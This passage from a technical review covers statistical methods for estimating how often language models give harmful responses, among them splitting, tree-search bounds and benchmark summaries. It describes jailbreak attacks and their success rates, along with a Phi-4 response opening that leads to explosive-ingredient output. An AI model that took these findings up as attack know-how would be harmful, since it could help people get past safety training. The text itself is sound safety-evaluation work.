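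| Method | Average estimate (×10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (×10⁻⁵) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, in theory | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping shown | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

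The best version was as precise as plain sampling with about 31,000 samples. It reduced the number of samples needed, but by far less than the 3,000-fold reduction in the ideal example, and the standard deviation is still larger than p. Reducing the typical error to 30% of p would take about 29 such runs, or 410,000 samples, compared with 900,000 for plain sampling. Liu and colleagues tried several groupings, so the best one's gain is probably partly due to luck.

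The method was worse than plain sampling when it used random groups or only the classifier's score as a guide. In the score-only version, 97% of the final responses were toxic, so a high share of harmful samples doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Many of those responses could be copies of a few early ones.

Weighted Ensemble was much better than plain sampling at finding any toxic stories. The best version estimated a probability of zero in only 2.9% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would find no toxic stories 84% of the time. The method therefore helps a tester who wants examples of a rare failure more than one who wants its probability.

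Liu and colleagues also compare how close each method's average estimate came to the reference estimate. The error was 4% for the best version in the table and 35% for importance sampling, but these figures can't be used to rank the methods because the reference estimate is itself too uncertain. It came from 1,048,576 plain samples, which contained only 13 toxic stories, giving a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.66 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

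The second test of the method used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with five seeds and 1,024 samples per run. The table gives the average estimate and the reported spread between runs, in percent. The last column is the standard error of plain sampling with 1,024 responses to one prompt.

| Type of request | Reference estimate | Weighted Ensemble | Importance sampling | Plain sampling error |
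|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.16 |

For disinformation and for hate and harassment, Weighted Ensemble was no more precise than plain sampling. At a harm rate of 2.6%, 1,024 plain responses already contain about 27 harmful ones, and Weighted Ensemble barely raised the rate, to 2.9% of its final responses. For illegal goods, the spread across five runs is less than half the plain-sampling error. That would be about a fivefold reduction in variance, but five runs are too few to distinguish it from no reduction.

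The evidence against importance sampling is stronger here than in the story test. For hate and harassment, its average estimate was 44% below the reference, far more than the variation between runs can explain. The proposal model probably missed some kinds of harm. Weighted Ensemble can't fail in quite this way, because it samples every token from the tested model.

For the same reason, its samples stay useful if the definition of harm changes. In the test with a widened definition, the reused importance samples gave an estimate 58% too low, while the versions grouped by activations gave estimates within 3% of the reference.

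The experiments show splitting doing better than two competing methods and, for one very small model, modestly better than plain sampling. They don't include a chatbot with p near 10⁻⁶, where splitting would matter most.

### Training a model to predict harm early

Weighted Ensemble uses existing signals, whereas Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a predictor of v in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) methods extend a population of samples step by step and copy the promising ones. The predictor, called the "twist", is a function that assigns every partial response a positive number, ideally proportional to v. Zhao and colleagues train it because the events they study depend on the finished text and so can't guide the sampling halfway through.

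Twisted SMC uses the predictor to steer token choices and to decide which partial responses to copy. Importance weights then correct for the steering, so a bad predictor makes the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare events in simulated systems, explains that this is better than using a trained classifier's probability estimate directly, because that estimate is biased if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated, and it has no error bar. Using the classifier as a twist removes both problems, since the estimate is right on average for any positive twist.

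The predictor is hard to train when harm is rare. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* points out that the training signal becomes sparse and uninformative if the target outputs are unlikely under the original model. The paper proposes refining the model repeatedly so that it produces these outputs more often.

Liu and colleagues took their toxic-story task from Zhao and colleagues and ran Twisted SMC on it for comparison. The standard deviation between runs was 4.31 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.5, so plain sampling would have been more precise. On the harmful requests, Twisted SMC estimated 0.79% for hate and harassment, against a reference of 3.79%, and found no harmful response about illegal goods in any of its five runs. As with the blunt proposal model described earlier, a method can be right on average and still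 give estimates that are far too low in most runs. These tests covered only one implementation, with 1,024 samples, and a better-trained predictor might do much better.

### Rewriting complete responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt transition path sampling, a method from chemical physics, to work with complete responses. They start with an ordinary response, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and compare the scores of the two versions. If the new score is at least as high, they keep the new version. If it is lower by d, they keep the new version with probability e^(−λd) and otherwise return to the old one. Repeating this many times produces a chain of responses that favours high scores.

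The number λ sets how strongly the chain favours high-scoring responses. At λ = 0, it samples from the tested model as usual. Raising λ in steps moves the chain towards rarer text, much as the stages do in splitting. The researchers then combine the samples from all values of λ. At each λ, the chain overrepresents a response with score s by a factor of e^(λs) times a constant, which can be worked out from the overlap between samples at neighbouring values of λ. Dividing by these factors recovers the probabilities under the tested model. The method needs only the text of the responses, as long as the tested model writes the new endings.

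Dorman and colleagues didn't test for harm. They had TinyStories-8M, an even smaller model than Liu and colleagues', continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They estimated how often the text would be very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length, and how often its overall probability would be unusually high or low. For each question, they generated about 400 million tokens and compared the result with plain sampling that used the same amount of computation. The chain reached events orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did, and its uncertainty intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates.

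Many of the hardest texts to read consisted of a single syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model assigned these texts a fairly high probability. Nobody would find such a failure by looking at typical outputs.

Accuracy was lower for the rarest events. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers regard the estimates for these events as probably right only to the order of magnitude. The cost is also high for a large model. At $40 per million output tokens, the price used earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, 400 million tokens for one prompt cost $16,000.

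Readability suits this method because almost any change to a text changes the score slightly. But if a judge gives every refusal a zero, the score can't guide the chain from refusals toward harmful responses. Dorman and colleagues note that such cases need a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates with the property of interest.

### When the prompt is random too

Splitting also works for the other kind of rate, the probability that a randomly drawn prompt fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called RARETRAP, where a list of 200 random numbers determines the prompt. A small second model turns the list into 40 tokens by picking those whose internal representations are nearest to points computed from the list. Most of the tested models use greedy decoding, so only the prompt is random. The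 tester needs only the tested model's responses.

Eshra and colleagues look for two wasteful behaviours: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition. They use a form of splitting called subset simulation, which for response length works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold.
2. Change the random numbers behind the kept prompts slightly, and accept a new prompt only if its response also passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
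3. Repeat from the new set until the threshold would reach 20,000 tokens.

For Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, the thresholds were 330 and then 562 tokens. In the third set of prompts, 39.4% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.39%, from 2,800 responses. Plain sampling with 2,800 responses would find about 11 responses that long, with a typical error of 30% of the estimate. Splitting could at best have about half that error, and it would probably do less well because the altered prompts resemble the ones they came from.

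The advantage is greater for rarer events. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 responses to estimate a 0.034% probability that a response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort reaches 20,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of responses would produce about one that long on average. For GPT-5.4 the estimate is 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, and the user would have seen no text. Both models ran with their providers' default settings, so their responses were random as well.

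In four comparisons on open models, the staged estimates, averaged over five runs, fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. The estimates also don't predict behavior in ordinary use. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the model's own token representations shaped the prompts and 0.93% when another model's did. The researchers therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts.

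### A rate that depends on the share of attackers

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to jailbreaks. It assumes a large population of users, a small share (η) of whom are attackers, and estimates how often a message leads to a violation. A second model attacks the tested model, Llama-3.1-8B, using PAIR, which rewrites a jailbreak prompt over several turns. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels the responses.

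Wang and colleagues compute the score from the classifier's internal activations. They find the direction along which these vary most and measure how far along it each response lies. This gives a graded signal even among responses classified as safe. The tester needs access to the classifier's activations but only needs text from the tested model. A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so they multiply the result by a correction factor derived from labelled examples.

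The estimates differed from the references by 2.6% on average, but the references' 95% intervals extended an average of 27.9% to either side, so the true error is unknown. The correction factor depended on the type of attack. On jailbreaks in the style of another method, GCG, the error was about 42% with the old factor and 2.9% with a new one.

Whether this problem needs splitting at all is doubtful. Wang and colleagues don't simulate a realistic mix of users. They treat violations from ordinary users as negligible and set

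violation rate = η × success rate of the attacks

The attacks succeed 5% to 25% of the time, and the overall rate is small only because the assumed η is small, such as one in a thousand. Without splitting, a tester could run 900 attacks to measure a 10% success rate to within about a tenth of its value, then multiply by η. Splitting would help if the rare violations came from the messages themselves, but the tester would then need a model of what ordinary users send.

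Under SCARCE's assumptions, its estimate exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time, even if the tester stops early. This guarantee limits only how far the estimate can be too high, so it gives a lower bound on the true probability of one-twentieth of the estimate. Wang and colleagues call it an upper bound, but a developer who wants to show that violations are rare needs an upper bound on the true probability. At a fixed stopping point, any estimate that is right on average and never negative has the same guarantee, by Markov's inequality.

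### Splitting inside the model

Like Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how often random input makes a small model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), changes the numbers in the last layer that the model uses to compute its token scores, rather than the input text, so the tester needs full access to the model.

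The method tracks the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. The difference is well suited to splitting because it rises smoothly as the target token approaches the highest score. At each level, the method copies the activations that pass the threshold and moves them in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings the difference back below the threshold.

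Parulekar and Liu decide which activations are plausible by fitting a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. The estimate is therefore the probability under the fitted distribution, and more samples can't correct a poor fit. On random hexadecimal text, some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the real one in its tails.

The researchers tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs, with target tokens in the same range of probabilities. The importance samplers often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method that recombines parts of activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

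### Why the ranking depends on the loss

Which of these estimators is best depends on how the comparison penalises different errors. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why it needed the curve fitted to known true values. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite without this adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate e, it is

loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = e

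The small number ε keeps the loss finite at e = 0, though still very large. The exponent α sets the relative penalty for the two kinds of error. Multiplying by q^(α−2) makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of e to q, so an estimate ten times too high gets about the same loss at q = 10⁻⁵ as at q = 10⁻⁹. For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low costs about as much as one that is ten times too high. At α = 2, which corresponds to Wu and Hilton's loss, the low estimate costs almost five times as much. This difference can reverse a ranking, as two imaginary estimators show (with ε close to zero):

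| Estimator | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 5 times too high for half the tokens, 5 times too low for the rest | 1.37 | 1.60 |

The second estimator is closer to the true value for every token, but it scores worse at α = 2 because of its low estimates. The same reversal occurred in the experiments. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

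Penalizing low estimates more heavily than high ones makes sense in a safety test, where missing a real risk usually does more harm than a false alarm. But a method that scores well under this penalty may simply overestimate, and a developer who uses it to compare two models could mistake a difference in overestimation for a difference in risk. A method that tends to overestimate also doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because the true probability of any particular token could still be higher than its estimate.

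## Bounds computed from the model's own token probabilities

The earlier estimates all rely on random draws, so chance can make any of them too high or too low. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can instead calculate the exact probability of any particular response. p can't be smaller than the combined probability of the harmful responses found so far.

### A tree of possible responses

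The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. It starts from the empty response and has one branch for each possible first token. Each of these splits into one branch for each possible second token, and so on. The probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities. Separate branches contain different responses, so their probabilities can be added.

Here is a small tree in which, for simplicity, a full set of harmful instructions is a single token:

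| Branch | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", then the end of the response | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | Harmless |
| "Sorry", then "but" | 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 | Unexplored |
| "Sorry", then any other token | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | Unexplored |
| "Sure", then the instructions | 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015 | Harmful |
| "Sure", then any other token | 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015 | Unexplored |
| Any other first token | 0.020 | Unexplored |

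The one harmful branch shows that p is at least 1.5%. The unexplored branches have a total probability of 13%. If all of them were harmful, p would be 14.5%, which is the upper bound. Suppose the tester then explores "Sorry, but" and finds that it leads to the instructions a tenth of the time. This adds 0.76 percentage points to the lower bound, raising it to 2.26%.

Given the judge's verdicts, this lower bound is certain, unlike a confidence limit, which has an error rate. The bound never falls as the search continues. It is valid whatever rule the tester uses to choose the next branch, so the rule can be a rough guess about where harm is likely.

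### Searching for harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues base their rule on the model's internal activations. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction associated with harm. The search scores each partial response by its probability and by how closely its activations match this direction. It extends the highest-scoring one with each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens, then repeats. They use half of the computing budget for this search and the other half to complete the most promising partial responses, choosing the most likely token at each step.

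When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search adds its probability to the bound and stops exploring that branch. This is valid only if a response that begins harmfully stays harmful however it continues. Most of the experiments used a list of forbidden words as the judge, which meets this condition because later tokens can't remove a word. With a judge that reads the whole response, the sum of these probabilities could exceed p, so the tester would have to follow each branch to its end and count only complete responses.

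The table shows results for a prompt requesting the ingredients of an explosive. The prompt was worded differently for Phi-4 than for the two Llama models. The search covered the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

| Model | Lower bound, temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
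| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response in any of these cases, so its lower limit was zero. This comparison is weak because the published upper limits imply that plain sampling drew only about 11 responses for Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, and about 70 for Llama 3.2 3B.

In the two-temperature test mentioned earlier, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was positive at temperature 1.0 but zero at 0.7, where no sample was harmful. A tree search could give a positive lower bound at 0.7 too, once it found one harmful branch.

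Some of the bounds are too small to matter in practice. If all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages were the Phi-4 prompt, a p of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ would mean one harmful response about every 36 years. The true p could be far higher, because the bound depends on how well the search went as well as on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, reducing the number of tokens considered at each step from 20 to 10 made the bound more than ten billion times lower, at 1 × 10⁻¹⁷. These bounds therefore can't be used to rank models or temperatures.

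The search did find a failure that few testers would think to look for. Phi-4 has a small chance of starting its response with the token "IAA", and when it does, it gives the ingredients.

### How close the bound comes to p

When harmful responses are common, plain sampling gives a much tighter lower limit. When asked for ways to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a response with a forbidden word 8.6% of the time at temperature 1.0. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit from sampling was 2.4%, while the tree search gave 4 × 10⁻⁹.

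The tree bound is so low because harmful answers come in many wordings. Suppose p is 1%, spread evenly over a million harmful responses. A search that finds a thousand of them gives a lower bound of 0.001%. Sampling needs only a few harmful responses to estimate p, however many the model could produce.

The bound can be close to p if a few responses hold most of the probability, as when a model recites text it has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model continues a passage from its training data with at most a few tokens changed. The search keeps the 20 most probable partial responses at each step. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which the model continued near-verbatim with a probability of about 1%, the lower bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000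 samples. The search took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, which would usually contain no match.

A search that stays near the model's most likely tokens will probably find a particular 50-token continuation whose probability is at least 0.001. The tokens of such a continuation must have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87. At most nine of them can differ from the model's most likely token, since each departure at least halves the probability. Harmful advice after a refusal-trained model's usual opening isn't constrained in this way, because thousands of improbable responses can add up to a substantial p.

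### Bounded Continuation Analysis

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, search only the first few tokens of the response. At each step, their method, Bounded Continuation Analysis, keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, up to a maximum of k tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) introduced this way of selecting tokens in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. With α = 0.99, k = 2 and a depth of eight tokens, the search keeps at most 2⁸ = 256 possible beginnings of the response. A language model labels each one as harmful or not, and the harmful mass is the total probability of those labeled harmful.

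The discarded probability is counted as "unknown". Rescaling the kept branches to add up to one would mean assuming that the discarded branches are harmful at the same rate. Without rescaling, the total probability of the kept branches labeled harmful is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the judge would label the first eight tokens harmful. It isn't necessarily a lower bound on p, because a response that starts by agreeing to help may still turn out harmless.

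Kapoor and colleagues tested four models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. None of the models gave a harmful response under greedy decoding. The researchers also tried 18 jailbreak templates, standard wrappers such as role-play, and recorded the highest harmful mass any template produced. To check the method, they drew 100 full responses from each model for each of 540 combinations of request and template. The last column gives the rank correlation between the harmful mass and the share of those responses that a different judge labelled harmful. A value of 1 would mean both measures rank the combinations in the same order.

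| Model | Harmful mass, plain request | Harmful mass, worst template | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |

On plain requests, the harmful mass for Mistral-7B is about 100 times that for Llama-3.1-8B, but greedy decoding showed no difference between the two models. Plain sampling would probably have revealed the difference too, since a p of 0.211 would give about 21 harmful responses in 100. But the tree takes less computation. It requires at most 255 runs of the model per prompt, each producing the probabilities for one next token, while sampling 100 responses of 300 tokens requires 30,000.

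The correlations are high enough to help a tester decide where to sample. For each request, the template with the highest harmful mass had a sampled failure rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a template picked at random. But the harmful mass isn't an estimate of p, and a check with 100 samples per combination gives little information about failures rarer than 1%.

### Why the upper bound is usually useless

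To get an upper bound on p from the tree, the tester has to count every unexplored branch as harmful. The unexplored share grows quickly with length. If the search keeps 90% of the probability at each of 20 tokens, the kept branches are guaranteed to cover only

0.9²⁰ = 12%

of all responses. Even if none of them is harmful, p could be as high as 88%. The actual coverage may be better, and the tester can find it by adding up the kept branches. But to guarantee an upper bound of 0.1%, the search would have to keep 99.995% of the probability at each of 20 tokens, or 99.9997% at each of 300.

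With Kapoor and colleagues' settings, the guarantee would be 0.99⁸ = 92%, but only if two tokens were always enough to reach 99%. When they aren't, the two-token limit still applies and the guarantee no longer holds. Even full coverage of the first eight tokens would leave the rest of the response unexamined.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, obtained useful upper bounds for some short answers. Their search always extends the most probable unfinished branch, and they capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens. They bound the probability of a harmless response; the figures below are converted to p, the probability of a harmful one. In one test, jailbreak prompts asked for a person's email address, and a response was harmful if it contained an address from a leaked set. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on p averaged 48.3% and 48.7% over 300 prompts, after only 16 runs of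 the model per prompt. The method works well here because a few addresses account for most of the probability.

On prompts that invited toxic text, the bounds for the same model averaged 9% and 32% after about 560 runs. In a third test, on insecure code, the gap between the bounds was 39 percentage points after about 220 runs per prompt, 25 points after 1,160 and 15 points after 6,130. If this trend continued, reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take hundreds of billions of runs. By contrast, the 2,995 harmless samples that put p below 0.1% at 95% confidence take fewer than 100,000 runs if each sample is 32 tokens long.

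Sampling settings that remove unlikely tokens make the tree much smaller. At temperature 0.7, keeping only the top 20 tokens and using a nucleus threshold of 0.8, the average gap on insecure code fell from 25 points to 1.1. The tighter bound applies only to a product that uses those settings.

Refusals are hard to confirm as safe because they too come in many wordings. Wadhwa and colleagues tested a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on the toxicity prompts. Its reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases, but the search confirmed that the final answer had a p of at most 10% in only one of them. A tester also can't assume that a response is harmless because it opens with a refusal. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) keeps such branches in its search for jailbreaks because models often refuse at first and comply later.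 Many of its searches ran out of time before exploring the whole tree.

Wadhwa and colleagues also compared their search with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. Following the most probable branches proved that p was above 10% for 8 to 47 of the 50 prompts, while the guided search proved it for 6 to 20. Harm with a probability above 10% is common enough to appear on probable branches, so this result doesn't show which search is better at finding rare harm.

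### Proving a risk and limiting it

For Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, the tree search proves that p is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ under the keyword judge. This refutes a claim that the model never gives the listed ingredients in response to that prompt. It doesn't show that such responses are rare, since p could still be 5%. If a tester then drew 2,995 responses under the same settings and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%.

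The lower bound is also easier to use across many prompts because it holds with certainty. A tester can search the trees of 300 prompts, stop each search at any time, and report only the prompt with the highest bound, all without the corrections that statistical bounds need to keep their error rate from rising.

The certainty of the bound depends on the accuracy of the judge and of the computed probabilities. One harmless response wrongly labelled harmful can push the bound above p, but the search lists the responses it counted, so a person can read the most probable ones and remove any mistakes. Errors in the probabilities are harder to spot. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test with identical settings, small differences in the token probabilities changed the verdict for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. A bound that only just exceeds a threshold is therefore weaker proof than it would be if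 the probabilities were exact.

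## Combining per-prompt probabilities into a benchmark score

Sampling, splitting and tree search all produce a figure for one prompt at a time, but developers usually publish a single number for a whole benchmark. There are several ways to compute that number from the harm probabilities p₁ to p_K of the K prompts, and the choice can change which of two models ranks as safer.

### Four summaries

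| Summary | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of pᵢ | What share of responses is harmful if users send all the prompts equally often? |
| Any-of-k rate | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ | For what share of the prompts would k tries produce a harmful response? |
| Share above a threshold t | share of prompts with pᵢ > t | How many of the prompts need a fix? |
| Maximum | largest pᵢ | How often does the worst prompt fail? |

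The any-of-k rate is relevant when an attacker wants an answer to one particular request and can keep trying. The maximum per-prompt probability is relevant when the attacker doesn't care which request succeeds.

The mean doesn't show how concentrated the risk is. The two sets of 100 prompts in the earlier example have the same mean, but in the first, benchmark A, every prompt has p = 1%, while in the second, benchmark B, one prompt always fails and the others never do. A third benchmark, C, also has a mean of 1%, with ten of its 100 prompts at p = 10% and the others never failing.

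| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any-of-10 rate | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Any-of-100 rate | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| Share above 5% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Maximum | 1% | 100% | 10% |

A looks worst by the any-of-100 rate and best by the maximum.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, found a prompt like the one in B. They sampled responses from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The model seemed to refuse most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

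Before reporting a maximum, a tester should read the prompt that produced it, because that prompt may not be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten prompts from another benchmark that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that always answers an allowed prompt would get a maximum of 100%, even though answering it is appropriate.

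### Rates with different k

Published any-of-k rates are often hard to compare because k differs. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older one, GCG. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses per prompt for their own attack, under varying settings, and needed only one success, but they sampled a single response per prompt for GCG. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

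Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. The mean stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many prompts but rose from almost zero to a small value for others, which is a shift from something like B towards something like A.

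They also found that sending each of 160 unmodified prompts 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at temperature 2.0, gave an any-of-50 rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, the 83% rate suggests that a new jailbreak with a high any-of-50 rate should have to beat 50 plain repeats.

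Even when two attacks are compared at the same k, their ranking may change at another k. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The one that makes small random changes to the prompt's text had the lower success rate with one attempt but the higher rate with 15.

### An unbiased estimate of the any-of-k rate

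A tester who has drawn n responses to a prompt can estimate its any-of-k rate for every k up to n. Suppose 2 of 100 responses are harmful and k is 10. If the tester picks 10 of the 100 responses at random, the chance that both harmful ones stay behind is 90/100 × 89/99 = 80.9%. The estimate is the remaining 19.1%. In general, with c harmful responses, it is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's any-of-k rate is the average of these estimates over all prompts.

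The formula is right on average because any k of the n responses are k independent draws. Each such group contains at least one harmful response with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the formula gives the share of all possible groups that contain one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formula for programming problems, where the event of interest is a program that passes its tests. The paper used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

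Substituting p̂ = c/n into 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ gives a result that is too low on average. The any-of-k rate climbs steeply and then flattens out as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. With p = 1% and n = k = 100, the true rate is 63%, but this shortcut gives 47% on average. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

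The unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If k equals n, it is 0 or 1 for each prompt, so only the average over many prompts is informative. If k is greater than n, the formula is undefined, so the tester has to extrapolate from an assumed distribution of p.

### Why the mean can't replace the separate probabilities

Putting the benchmark's mean into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has the opposite effect and overstates the any-of-k rate, because of the same flattening curve. Prompts with a high p soon level off near 100%, while prompts that never fail stay at zero. Using the mean for every prompt removes this spread. For benchmark B and k = 100, the formula gives 63% instead of 1%.

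The error is large on real data too. With the mean failure rate of 7.54% that Broadwater and Broadwater measured for Qwen, the formula predicts that practically every prompt would fail at least once in 150 tries, but only 27% did.

A published single-try score therefore gives only a range for the any-of-k rate. The rate is at least the mean, as in B, and at most 1 − (1 − mean)ᵏ, as in A.

### How precise the mean is

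If the prompts are a random sample from a wider population, such as all the harmful requests that users might send, the measured mean varies between tests because each test draws different prompts and because responses to the same prompt vary.

Let τ² be the variance of p between prompts in the population. A prompt's measured share of harmful responses is its p plus sampling noise, and the noise has the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n. The two variances add up, and averaging over K independent prompts divides both by K:

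variance of the mean = τ²/K + average of p(1 − p)/(nK)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for benchmark scores in general. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard error of the mean, in percentage points, for 100 prompts drawn from populations with the same mix of prompts as A, B and C.

| Responses per prompt | A | B | C |
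|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

In A, all the uncertainty comes from sampling, so a hundred times as many responses cut the error to a tenth. In B, repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the error because the result is the same every time. The top row is the same for all three because the two variances add up to mean × (1 − mean) when n is 1.

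### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

With a fixed total of N = nK responses, the variance of the mean is

(n × τ² + average of p(1 − p))/N

This is smallest at n = 1, so the tester should use as many prompts as possible and sample each once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a measure of how models' responses differ, assuming new prompts cost nothing.

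Good harmful prompts do cost something, because someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs a and a response costs b, the best number of responses per prompt is

n = √(a/b × average of p(1 − p)/τ²)

For population C, the average of p(1 − p) is ten times τ². If a prompt costs $5 and a response costs 2.7 cents, as estimated earlier, the tester should draw about 43 responses per prompt. Even ready-made prompts cost a little. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the model has to process each new prompt once but can reuse that work for further responses.

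To use the formula, the tester needs a rough value of τ² from a pilot test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the method added new questions first, then reworded prompts once the new questions ran out.

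Sampling each prompt once is a good plan only for estimating the mean. It can't distinguish A from B, and it gives no any-of-k estimate for k above 1.

### When the claim covers only the tested prompts

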